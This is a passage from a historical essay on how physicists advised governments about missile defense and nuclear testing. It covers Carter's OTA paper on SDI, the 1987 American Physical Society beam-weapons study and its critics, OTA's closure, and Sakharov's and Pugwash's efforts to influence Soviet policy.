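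Much of the new interest was in lasers and particle beams that could destroy a missile in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when its engines are burning. During this phase, a missile is hot and easy to see, and it still carries all its warheads. Later it may release ten warheads among many decoys. To hit missiles over Soviet territory, the United States would have to put weapons or mirrors in space.

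OTA expected Congress to ask about these ideas, and in 1983 it hired Carter, by then at MIT, to study them. Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish his findings in time for a hearing in April 1984. Carter had full access to classified studies but found that he could explain the subject without using secrets, because the physics was well known and the proposed weapons were still too vague for secret details to matter.

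In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) defined a "near-perfect" defense as one that let through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal. This definition was generous, since just 5 megatons exploded over the ten largest American cities could kill several million people. He concluded that the chance of meeting even this standard was "so remote" that neither the public nor national policymakers should count on it.

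One reason was that the Soviet Union could shorten the boost phase. The American MX burned for three minutes and the Soviet SS-18 for five. Studies for the Pentagon had found that a missile about the size of the MX could finish burning in less than a minute if it carried a quarter less payload. At that point it would still be inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot reach.

Cost was another reason. Carter imagined an attacker with ten warheads and a defender whose interceptors never miss but can each protect only the area around one target. If the attacker sends one warhead at each of ten missile silos, the defender can save one silo with one interceptor. But to save all of ten cities, the defender needs ten interceptors at each, since the attacker might aim all ten warheads at the same city.

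| Attacking warheads | Interceptors to save one of ten silos | Interceptors to save all ten cities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 2 | 200 |

When the attacker adds ten warheads, a defense of silos needs one more interceptor, while a defense of cities needs 100 more. These ratios do not apply to boost-phase weapons, which can attack a missile regardless of its target. But nobody had yet built a boost-phase weapon that met the required standard, even in a laboratory.

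Carter wrote that he was offering a technical judgment, since nobody could prove what future inventions would do. He left open whether a limited defense, such as one protecting missile silos, would be worthwhile. Still, he came close to making a recommendation when he told Congress what should not guide national policy.

OTA had published his work as a "background paper", which did not need the board's approval. The paper cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking the board. So the legislators on the board, whose approval normally protected OTA from charges of bias, had never approved its most controversial publication.

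### The Pentagon's demand for withdrawal

On June 4, 1984, Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft asked OTA to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon said it contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". SDI's study team, the Los Alamos laboratory and three prominent physicists had written critiques of the paper.

The quarrel was partly about SDI's purpose. Reagan had spoken of freeing people from the threat of nuclear war. Taft, when he was the Pentagon's general counsel, had written in a letter that the purpose was to deter war, and had objected to a bill in Congress that described it as saving lives in wartime. Carter quoted the letter in his paper and concluded that the program's goal remained unclear. If SDI aimed only to make a Soviet attack less certain of success, Carter's main finding did not show that it would fail.

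OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three people to review the paper and the Pentagon's critiques: the physicist Charles Townes, who had helped JASON get started; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. All three praised Carter's work and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it, and he followed their advice.

Warner objected that all three already doubted strategic defense, and he had a point. Townes had told The New York Times a year earlier that a perfect defense was "quite impractical", and Carter thanked Kent in the paper for his help. But the three were not hostile to the Pentagon. Townes had led two studies of the MX for Reagan's defense secretary. Their support is good evidence that the paper was competent, but it was not an independent verdict.

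The complaint about secrecy was more serious. Carter and Peter Sharfman, the OTA manager in charge, had shown a draft to an Army missile-defense official. According to Warner, the official warned them on April 10 that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the SDI office. OTA published the paper two weeks later without formal clearance from either. A scientist at Livermore complained that Carter had revealed protected ideas.

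Senator James McClure asked the FBI to investigate, but it declined to act without a request from OTA's board or an affected agency. Senator Orrin Hatch, a member of the board, took the matter to the Senate Ethics Committee. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to pursue the case because it would have had to publicly identify the secret passages and admit that its own procedures had been lax. Instead, it began working with OTA on a standard clearance procedure.

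OTA kept its access to secret information despite the dispute. On September 7, 1984, the CIA briefed Sharfman and two colleagues on topics they had asked about, according to the CIA's *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* (1984).

There is little sign that the paper changed government policy. Carter wrote in Harvard Kennedy School Magazine's *Faculty Career Profile* that it reached the Oval Office, but Reagan kept the program. The paper had more effect on public debate, where many people took it for OTA's official verdict. Gibbons had encouraged that impression by reading large parts of it aloud at the Senate hearing. OTA's advisory council told him to make sure the office published nothing similarly flawed again.

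### OTA's later reports on SDI

OTA was more cautious in its full study the next year, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), which it meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. The study's panel included Carter, Garwin and Drell, but also Frederick Seitz, who had signed one of the critiques of Carter's paper. OTA observed that SDI did not appear to aim at protecting the population against a determined Soviet attack. Officials hoped instead to make defenses cheaper than the missiles needed to defeat them, and then to negotiate large cuts in those missiles.

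Congress then ordered a study of whether SDI could work and survive an attack, including whether anyone could write reliable software for it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) followed the American Physical Society's 1987 study of beam weapons, but it also examined the rockets that the Pentagon hoped to deploy first. It made these main findings:

- **Effectiveness:** under optimistic assumptions, the United States could deploy a first system between 1995 and 2000. The system might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of those attacking.
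- **Survival:** Soviet missiles with nuclear warheads could seriously threaten the system's satellites.
- **Software:** there was a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. OTA defined this as losing at least 90 percent of its performance.

OTA worried that nobody could realistically test the software for a missile defense. Telephone networks had become dependable only after years of use and repair, but a missile defense would probably have to work in its first and only war. SDI officials replied that the problems were manageable and that the military had deployed other systems, including the Minuteman missile, without testing them completely.

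The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system would "likely" fail catastrophically. OTA's wording meant only that the probability of such a failure was large enough to take seriously.

OTA delivered a classified version of the report to Congress in August 1987, but it and the Pentagon didn't agree on what could be made public until the following spring. The SDI office helped OTA get most of the report released. The Pentagon withheld three chapters on how an enemy might defeat the system, though OTA insisted that they contained nothing useful to an adversary. OTA was free to reach its own conclusions but needed the Pentagon's consent to publish the evidence for some of them.

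### Carter's later career

Carter's career continued after his unwelcome report. He moved to Harvard in 1984 and won tenure there within a few years. In 1993 he became an assistant secretary of defense under Perry, one of his reviewers in 1984. He held two more senior Pentagon posts from 2009 to 2013 and returned as secretary of defense in 2015, according to Breaking Defense.

He later joked that the dispute was "certainly a way of getting one's name and work known quickly". He had a university job during the dispute, and by his account most scientists agreed with him. All his senior appointments came from Democratic presidents. A Pentagon official who publicly contradicted Reagan would have run a greater risk.

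Carter was also able to return to government without giving up his 1984 views. He had doubted that a shield would work against thousands of Soviet warheads, but left room for more modest defenses. In 2010, as the Pentagon's head of acquisition, he said that the end of the Cold War had made effective missile defense possible, according to *Cold War Finale Made Missile Defense Possible* (2010).

### Why Congress closed OTA

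In 1995 a newly Republican Congress voted to end OTA's funding as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. The savings were tiny, since OTA had cost about $15 million a year in the mid-1980s. But legislators who were cutting other agencies could say they had also cut one of their own.

In the debate, critics mainly argued that OTA duplicated work that could be done by others, such as the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), the National Academies and universities. They also called it slow. A report that took two years could easily miss the vote it was meant to inform. OTA worked faster on Carter's paper by skipping the board's approval, but that left the agency more exposed to charges of bias.

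Such charges dated back to at least 1977, when Marjorie Holt, a Republican congresswoman, resigned from the board, saying that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. Critics on the left called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House. In March 1984, a month before Carter's paper appeared, the Republican senator Ted Stevens warned that by taking on such partisan subjects, Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. The warning carries some weight because Stevens was one of OTA's patrons. But OTA survived for another eleven years, so the SDI dispute was probably not the main cause of its closure, though some Republicans may still have remembered it.

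OTA's neutrality may also have left it with few defenders. Because it did not recommend policies, no party or lobby relied on it to win arguments. Congress was its only customer, whereas JASON had a second customer that kept it going in 2019. The critics' complaint that OTA served only a narrow group in Congress fits this explanation. On the other hand, a more partisan office might have closed sooner. The drive to cut the budget best explains why OTA closed in 1995, and the office's lack of committed supporters helps explain why it was so easy to cut.

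### Attempts to replace it

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board. Members introduced bills to restore its funding in 2003 and 2004, as the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) records. In 2018 Carter called for its revival after watching senators struggle to question Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. The R Street Institute, a think tank, also called for this that year in *Bring in the Nerds*, which answered objections including the cost, the perception that OTA had been ideologically biased, and the embarrassment to Congress of reversing itself. In 2019 the House voted $6.0 million for OTA, but the final spending law included no money for it, and the office has not reopened.

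Congress built up GAO instead. From 2002 to 2019, GAO produced 16 technology assessments, about as many as OTA completed in a single year. This weakens the argument that other organizations could easily take over OTA's work. In 2019, GAO created a dedicated unit, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 analysts and plans to expand to 140, nearly the size of OTA's permanent staff in 1984.

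GAO's growth has made OTA harder to revive. In 2018 lawmakers ordered a study of whether Congress needed a separate source of scientific advice. The National Academy of Public Administration carried out the study and recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office for a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate bringing back OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO.

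## Reviews of contested weapons by the American Physical Society

A scientific society can study a weapon without a request from officials, and Congress cannot close it by cutting its budget, as it did with OTA. The American Physical Society (APS) is a professional organization of physicists. In November 1983, five months before OTA published Carter's paper, the APS council authorized a study of directed-energy weapons, the lasers and particle beams proposed for SDI. APS published the report in April 1987.

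### Secret data and independent conclusions

The society wanted secret data, and the Pentagon had its own reason to provide them. Richard DeLauer, the undersecretary of defense for research, endorsed an impartial study in December 1983, writing that it could help "in coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims", according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who directed the SDI office, also promised to cooperate.

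Under this bargain, the panel could see classified information and question the laboratories and contractors. The government could remove secrets from the report before publication, but the society kept control of the conclusions. The society also avoided government money. Physics Today reported that Reagan's science adviser offered to try to arrange federal funding, but that two private foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, gave $200,000 each and the society paid the rest.

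The panel's leaders were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. By their count, the panel had 16 members. Several came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the Sandia weapons laboratory and West Point. Others came from universities, including Edwin Salpeter, who had left JASON over Vietnam. A separate committee reviewed the draft, and its members included Herbert York, Wolfgang Panofsky, Charles Townes and Michael May.

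The panel sent the SDI office a text of more than 800 pages on September 25, 1986, believing it contained no secrets. In December the office replied that roughly half of it was classified. The two sides went through the text paragraph by paragraph, and panel members replaced secret material with their own calculations or published sources. Officials at the State and Energy departments, the three armed services and the defense secretary's office then read the new version. On March 21, 1987, Patel received a censored version that the panel found unacceptable, and he negotiated to restore some of the deletions. The government cleared the report in April.

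Several panel members accused Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger of delaying the report for political reasons, according to Yoo's *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*. Another member told Physics Today that the report was delayed because few officials wanted to read 800 pages, and that some of the SDI office's own staff had pushed hard to get it out. Both explanations may be right, since different offices handled the report.

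George Pake, who chaired the review committee, wrote that the report's only significant loss was some detail about how an attacker could defeat the weapons. The Pentagon withheld the same kind of material from OTA a year later. Pake also assured readers that no secret information would invalidate the report's basic conclusions, an assurance that a physicist without a clearance could not have given.

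### Why the panel kept to physics

The panel asked whether beam weapons could become powerful and accurate enough to stop missiles, and whether they could survive an attack. It did not consider whether the United States should build them, nor did it cover arms control, the software to run a battle, or kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it. The society had promised rough cost estimates in its grant proposal, but Pake explained that nobody knew enough about the hardware to make them.

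In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), the two chairmen attribute this restraint mainly to the panel members' widely different political views. The members reached unanimity only by removing political statements from the report and agreeing on a reasonable range for each technical assumption. Patel told reporters that the panel had not said whether SDI would work because it did not know "what 'it' is and what 'works' means".

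### How far the weapons had to go

Bloembergen, Patel and colleagues found in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* that most crucial parts of a beam weapon had to improve by several orders of magnitude, but they did not call the weapons impossible. They estimated that scientists would need at least a decade of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether such weapons could work.

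The table gives some of their figures, with a later correction to the first row.

| Weapon | Reached | Needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser, powered by burning gases | more than 1 megawatt | about 20 megawatts | about 20 times |
| Excimer laser, which fires ultraviolet pulses | 10 kilojoules per pulse | at least 100 megajoules | 10,000 times |
| Neutral particle beam | the required current, at about a hundredth of the voltage | 0.1 ampere at a few hundred million volts | about 100 times |
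| Electron beam guided by a laser | 95 meters | more than 1,000 kilometers | more than 10,000 times |

The excimer laser's pulse would vaporize a thin layer of the missile's skin so suddenly that the recoil would break the structure. The laser would be too heavy to put in space, so it would stay on the ground and send its beam to a relay mirror in orbit. The relay would pass the beam to a second mirror, which would aim it at the missile. The panel assumed that only a quarter of the energy would reach the missile.

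The pulse energy E that the laser must produce is therefore four times the energy that must reach the target:

E = 4 × F × πr²,

where F is the energy needed on each square centimeter and r is the radius of the spot the beam makes. With F at 5 kilojoules and a radius of 40 centimeters, about 25 megajoules must reach the missile and the laser must produce about 100. The best laser of this type had produced a ten-thousandth of that. A smaller spot would help a great deal, because halving the radius cuts the energy to a quarter. But light spreads as it travels, and this beam would have to travel a very long way.

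A particle beam weapon must fire neutral atoms, because the earth's magnetic field bends the path of charged particles. It accelerates hydrogen atoms with an extra electron, then strips that electron off. Air would knock off another electron and make the atoms charged again, so the weapon has to be in space and cannot hit anything below about 120 kilometers.

Even effective weapons might not have stopped a Soviet attack. The panel estimated that the Soviet Union could launch half a million warheads and decoys, so a defense that stopped 80 percent of them in the boost phase would still face 100,000 objects. The panel also warned that a beam too weak to stop missiles might still destroy the defender's satellites, which follow known orbits and have delicate mirrors and sensors.

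### The critics and the panel's replies

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization praised the body of the report but called its conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". The organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) argued that the report was already out of date. For example, the organization had produced the full particle-beam current at 5 million volts, and it described the remaining increase in energy as "a modest extrapolation". The panel had put much the same gap at two orders of magnitude.

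On May 19 three physicists told House Republicans that the report contained errors of up to a hundredfold, and that all of them made missile defense look harder than it was. The three were Frederick Seitz, a former APS president who then chaired SDI's science advisory committee; Lowell Wood of Livermore; and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos.

SDI's defenders were right to criticize the report's figure for the chemical laser's power. The summary gave it as just over 200 kilowatts, a hundred times too weak for a weapon, while a later chapter gave more than a megawatt. Physics Today (1987) traced the mistake to the security review. The panel's draft had the correct figure, but the SDI office changed it. After a magazine printed the true number, the office let the panel use it, and the panel corrected the chapter but forgot the summary. The panel fixed the error that summer and added that engineers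 could not scale up the existing laser and would need a new design.

The dispute over the excimer laser was mostly about assumptions. Canavan put a spot radius of 10 centimeters into the report's own formula and got about 6 megajoules instead of 100. He also assumed that ten lasers would share the targets, while the panel assumed that one would engage them all. These two choices account for the "factor of 160" by which he said the panel was wrong. In June Patel replied that Canavan had used a formula meant for X-rays. By November Bloembergen and Patel were relying on a better argument, that a beam relayed through space could not make such a small spot.

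The panel partly conceded the point about power supplies. It had written in its summary that a particle-beam weapon in space would need 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Wood and Canavan calculated 30, and the panel then lowered its estimate to 200, within a range of 100 to 1,000.

The ten-year estimate was harder to defend. The SDI office objected that no analysis in the report supported it, and Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, a member of the panel, partly agreed. He told the *Albuquerque Tribune* that the estimate was an overgeneralization because some components were much more advanced than others. He also thought the report showed that SDI was feasible, since the panel had found no law of physics against it. *The New York Times* had reported the same findings under a headline about physicists' doubts.

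Wood suggested that some panel members had opposed SDI from the start. Canavan disavowed this, saying that the fault was "not in the panel's politics but in its math". This concession was unusual in the SDI debate. The panel had helped make it possible by publishing its equations, which let a hostile expert rework them and say exactly where he disagreed.

### The Council's statement

The day after the society released the report, its council issued a policy statement opposing any early commitment to deploying SDI and warning that even a few nuclear weapons getting through would cause unprecedented suffering. The council said its concerns went beyond the study, but it printed the study's findings on the same page.

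Seitz cited this as proof that the society was making a political declaration. Fourteen people from the study group also objected. In an open letter, *The APS Council and the DEW study*, Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues (1987) complained that the council had included them in statements on "matters neither we nor they studied". Val Fitch, the society's president, replied that the press had almost ignored the statement, but conceded that its timing may have helped people who wanted to discredit the report.

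Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who had led an APS study of nuclear reactor accidents, described a stricter approach. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked him four times whether to change emergency plans. Each time Wilson answered that his group had not studied the question, though he offered to give his own opinion the next day. Sidney Drell, Fitch's predecessor, kept his views on SDI out of the society's meetings and journals for more than three years while he was one of its officers. In his farewell speech, *Thoughts of a retiring APS president* (Drell, 1987), he opposed early deployment and supported a smaller research program. Such restraint gave the society credibility, but its members had to wait years to hear what one of the country's best-informed physicists thought of SDI.

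### Whether the study changed SDI

Congress was already cutting SDI's budget requests before the report appeared. The following figures come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*, with percentages calculated from them:

| Fiscal year | Requested (billions) | Appropriated (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $3.7 | $2.8 | 76% |
| 1987 | $4.8 | $3.2 | 67% |
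| 1988, the first budget after the report | $5.2 | $3.6 | 69% |
| 1989 | $4.5 | $3.7 | 82% |

The share rose slightly in 1988, when it should have fallen if the report had turned Congress against SDI. On May 12, 1987, less than three weeks after the report's release, the House also voted 307 to 105 against an amendment to end SDI's funding, according to Voteview. A ban on testing one of SDI's kinetic weapons failed by only 13 votes, but the panel had not studied kinetic weapons.

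By 1989, SDI planners had put off beam weapons until well into the 21st century and were concentrating on kinetic weapons, Rhea wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine. But this shift was under way by the end of 1986, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, and Rhea attributed it to budgets. The SDI office had seen the panel's draft by then, so the draft may have influenced the shift, but no evidence shows that it did.

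The report probably added to doubts in Congress. *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, listed it among several recent setbacks for the program. Another came that August, when a report from Livermore itself found that kinetic weapons in space would not provide an effective shield, according to *Space guns will not shield US from missiles, defense lab says* (Kaplan, 1987).

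### What a narrow question cost

A single adviser could have calculated the energy of a laser pulse, and Carter had done much of this work alone. But the Pentagon could treat his paper as one man's mistake and demand that OTA withdraw it. A unanimous panel that included scientists from the military's own laboratories was harder to dismiss. The society could also pay for the work, negotiate over deletions and publish the result in a journal that physicists already trusted.

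The study took so long that the SDI office had changed its immediate plans before the report came out, which made the report less relevant. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, Holmes (1987) complained that a study of beams alone could not support conclusions about the whole program. He had a point, since the panel had left out the weapons that officials now wanted to deploy first. Garwin and Bethe had avoided this problem in 1968 by writing about the system the government was about to build.

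In 2003, the year after the United States left the ABM Treaty, a panel of the society led by the physicists Daniel Kleppner and Frederick Lamb studied boost-phase defense against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, this time including kinetic weapons. It found that such a defense might stop some slow-burning liquid-fuel missiles, but solid-fuel missiles would usually burn out before they could be intercepted. Even a light space-based system would need at least a thousand interceptors.

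Lamb also chaired the study behind the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). By the time the report appeared, President Trump had ordered the much larger missile defense program now called Golden Dome. Earlier policy had aimed to stop a small number of missiles from a minor nuclear power, but Golden Dome is also meant to defend against Russia and China. The program initially received $25 billion, according to *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025).

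Critics of Golden Dome quickly used the study. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites the study's finding that the current system, which intercepts warheads in mid-flight, cannot be expected within 15 years to reliably stop more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. If so, the system has little chance against a large Russian attack. But Golden Dome would add new interceptors in space, so this finding alone does not show whether the whole program could work.

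No detailed official reply like the SDI office's in 1987 is known. General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, told a House subcommittee that the military could "field a credible defense now" by improving and multiplying existing systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome*. He added that using a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper weapons would be economically unsustainable in the long term. He was not answering the society, and his claim conflicts with its finding only if he meant a credible defense against long-range ballistic missiles.

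## Soviet weapons scientists as policy actors, from Sakharov to Velikhov

Soviet physicists had no organization like the American Physical Society, which could pay for its own study of SDI and publish conclusions that the Pentagon disliked. The state employed and housed them, controlled what they published and chose who could travel abroad. But it depended on the few people who could design its weapons, and some of them tried to use that dependence to change policy.

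### What the state gave Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen-bomb program in 1948, when he was 27. He had twice refused to leave pure physics, but this time, he wrote, "nobody bothered to ask my consent". In 1950 he moved to "the Installation", a secret weapons laboratory in the closed town of Sarov. Prisoners had built its roads and housing, and every morning they marched past his window. According to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, a biography that draws on his memoirs, he received an enormous salary and half a cottage for his family. After the successful bomb test of August 1953, the government added a car and a country house, and the Academy of Sciences made him a full member at 32. He received the title Hero of Socialist Labor three times, always in secret.

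Sakharov's usefulness also protected him. In 1948 he refused to join the Communist Party and told a security general that he condemned the mass arrests of innocent people, yet nobody punished him. In December 1952 he and ten other physicists wrote to Lavrenty Beria, who ran the atomic program, about a press campaign against Einstein's theories. They pointed out that atomic technology depended on relativity and quantum theory. The purge they feared never came, although Stalin's death three months later may also have helped prevent it.

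This protection gave Sakharov no say over the weapons. In November 1955 a hydrogen-bomb test killed a soldier and a young girl. At the banquet that evening, he proposed a toast that their devices would always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, answered with a crude joke. Sakharov took this to mean that scientists would make the bombs and others would decide how to use them.

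### The carbon-14 calculation

In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the atomic program, asked Sakharov to write an article denouncing the American "clean" hydrogen bomb, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Even a clean bomb would release neutrons. The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii had just pointed out that these neutrons turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which is radioactive and has a half-life of about 5,700 years. Living things absorb it along with ordinary carbon.

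To estimate the harm, Sakharov had to know how much of the new carbon-14 would decay inside people over thousands of years. He found a shortcut in nature. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14 at a known rate, and scientists had measured the steady radioactivity that this causes in living carbon. Dividing the radioactivity of one gram by the number of atoms formed worldwide each second gave him the number of decays that one new atom would eventually cause in that gram. In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, first published in June 1958, Sakharov used these figures:

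| Quantity | Sakharov's figure |
|---|---|
| Neutrons released per megaton | 2.25 × 10²⁶ |
| Eventual decays per gram of carbon, for each neutron | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Eventual decays per gram of carbon, per megaton | 4.5 million |
| Resulting dose to each person | 0.00075 roentgen |
| Average future population | 30 billion |
| Cases of serious harm per person, per roentgen | 0.0003 |

The number of victims is the dose multiplied by the population and the risk:

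0.00075 × 30 billion × 0.0003 ≈ 6,750.

Sakharov estimated that each megaton would claim about 6,600 victims over roughly 8,000 years, counting both people with hereditary diseases and those who would die early of cancer or other causes. Including strontium and cesium, the better-known parts of fallout, raised his estimate to about 10,000 per megaton. He assumed that tests up to then had totaled 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 victims.

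The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Radiation scientists still commonly make this assumption, but nobody could pick out the extra cases among illnesses with other causes. Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, compared the result with modern figures. Sakharov's estimate for carbon-14 comes to 3 million people when scaled up to the 440 megatons that all countries eventually exploded in the atmosphere, which is within von Hippel's own range of 1.3 to 5.2 million. The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov assumed a much larger future population than the United Nations does but a lower risk of cancer.

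Defenders of testing compared its victims with those of car accidents, as deaths that had to be accepted for the sake of progress. Sakharov replied that car accidents result from individual carelessness, for which the law can hold somebody responsible. Every atmospheric test was certain to cause harm, but nobody could prove that it had killed a particular person.

Sakharov's conclusions suited the government at the time. On March 31, 1958, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had announced a halt to testing and challenged the West to do the same. Khrushchev personally approved a popular version of Sakharov's article for a magazine distributed only to foreign readers. But when the West kept testing, he ordered Soviet scientists to prepare new tests. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces a page of Sakharov's memoirs that lists his suggestions for avoiding the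 tests. He proposed waiting a full year, redesigning the weapons so that they could enter service untested, and putting more money into computers. Soviet tests resumed on September 30 anyway. The government had used his science while it was convenient and then ignored it, which is close to co-optation, though Sakharov believed what he wrote.

### Khrushchev's rebuke and the partial test ban

By the end of 1958 all three nuclear powers had stopped testing. On July 10, 1961, Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting of nuclear scientists that Soviet tests would resume. Sakharov argued in a note he passed to Khrushchev that resuming tests would help the United States improve its weapons and do lasting damage to the test-ban talks. At dinner Khrushchev answered him in front of the others for half an hour or more. He said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, and that scientists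 should make bombs and leave politics to the specialists.

Sakharov obeyed, and on October 30 the Soviet Union tested a bomb built under his direction. Its yield was more than 50 megatons, and the explosion remains the largest people have ever caused. He had halved the bomb's design yield to reduce contamination, but by his own 1958 figures, the carbon-14 from 50 megatons would still harm about 330,000 people. He received his third Hero of Socialist Labor medal for the bomb, and Khrushchev embraced him at the ceremony.

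In September 1962 two Soviet laboratories were about to test warheads of nearly the same design. Sakharov thought one test was enough and offered to give up his own laboratory's. Officials scheduled both. He telephoned Khrushchev to stop the second, but Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, moved it forward by several hours so that Sakharov could not interfere. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept. He concluded that "you can't sit on two chairs at once". Few American advisers could have telephoned the president about a single test, but Sakharov's access did not change the decision.

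Sakharov may have had more success the next spring. His colleague Viktor Adamsky wrote a memorandum to Khrushchev suggesting that he get around the dispute over inspections by proposing a ban on tests everywhere except underground. Sakharov used his connections to get the memorandum to the leadership quickly, and Khrushchev proposed such a treaty that July.

The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with finally convincing Soviet leaders, and von Hippel, citing Sakharov's memoirs, writes that this time they listened. The summary of Adamsky's article, *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, refers only to an attempt to influence them. The timing fits, but Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests years earlier, and Khrushchev had turned him down. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had since given both governments a reason to want an agreement. The memorandum probably helped Khrushchev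 to see a partial ban as a way to reach agreement, but he might well have accepted one without it.

### The 1968 essay and its cost

Sakharov stayed at the Installation, partly because he thought his presence might be decisive in a future crisis. In July 1967 he wrote to the leadership in secret, urging it to accept an American proposal that both countries stop building missile defenses. He also asked permission to discuss the subject in print, but officials refused.

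The following spring Sakharov wrote a long essay, *Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*. He argued that peace depended on open societies and human rights, and that the capitalist and socialist systems should gradually grow more alike. He let a friend circulate typed copies, knowing that some might reach the West. In *Sakharov*, an excerpt from his memoirs, he recalled that Yuli Khariton, the Installation's scientific director, brought him the KGB chief's request to withdraw the essay. Khariton read it overnight and called it awful, and Sakharov answered that it contained his beliefs.

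A Dutch newspaper published Sakharov's essay on July 6, 1968. Sakharov heard the news on a foreign radio station four days later, went to his office the next morning to tell Khariton, and never returned there. Unlike Oppenheimer, he had no lawyers or hearing. Slavsky summoned him to the ministry, called the essay "a dangerous muddle" and reproached him for criticizing privileges Sakharov had enjoyed himself.

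Sakharov became the best-known defender of human rights in the Soviet Union and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he spent nearly seven years under constant watch. In March 1981, at a dental clinic, the KGB stole his bag, which held his scientific notes, 14 months of his diary and the manuscript of his memoirs. He had to start rewriting the book from memory.

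### Pugwash and the Doty-Millionshchikov talks

Other Soviet scientists, with their government's permission, tried to influence policy by talking to Western colleagues. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, which Albert Einstein had endorsed shortly before his death. It called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program, helped Russell recruit signers. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village after which the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are named.

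Participants spoke as individuals, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments. Some of them also advised those governments and could report what they had heard. The Soviet participants needed official approval to attend. Sakharov never got approval while he worked on weapons, and he first took part in 1988.

In 1964, a smaller group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, split off from Pugwash. Its organizers were Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Missile defense was one of its main subjects. The Americans argued that if one country built a defense, the other would build more missiles to overcome it, so nobody could limit missiles without limiting defenses too. As Gronlund notes, the Soviet scientists did not accept this at first. Neither did their government. At a summit in June 1967,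 Premier Aleksei Kosygin told President Johnson's team that defensive weapons were not the problem, but the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty five years later.

The best evidence that the scientists helped to change Soviet minds is a report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy in September 1972. According to von Hippel, it credited the treaty partly to the informal talks. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later obtained a copy from the Academy's archive. The report carries some weight because it was written at the time by a man close to the leadership. But Millionshchikov was reporting to his own institution on meetings he had helped to run, so he had good reason to say they had been worthwhile.

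Soviet officials also heard the argument from American officials. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Dobrynin recalled a lunch on January 16, 1964, at which William Foster, the director of the American arms control agency, suggested that both countries give up large missile defenses. Foster put the cost at $15 billion to $20 billion or more. By 1969 Soviet leaders also had to consider that the United States might build a better system than theirs. The study group probably made the argument familiar and respectable among Soviet experts, who could then explain it when their leaders had other reasons to listen. It is harder to show that the treaty would have failed without those experts.

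### Velikhov and the response to SDI

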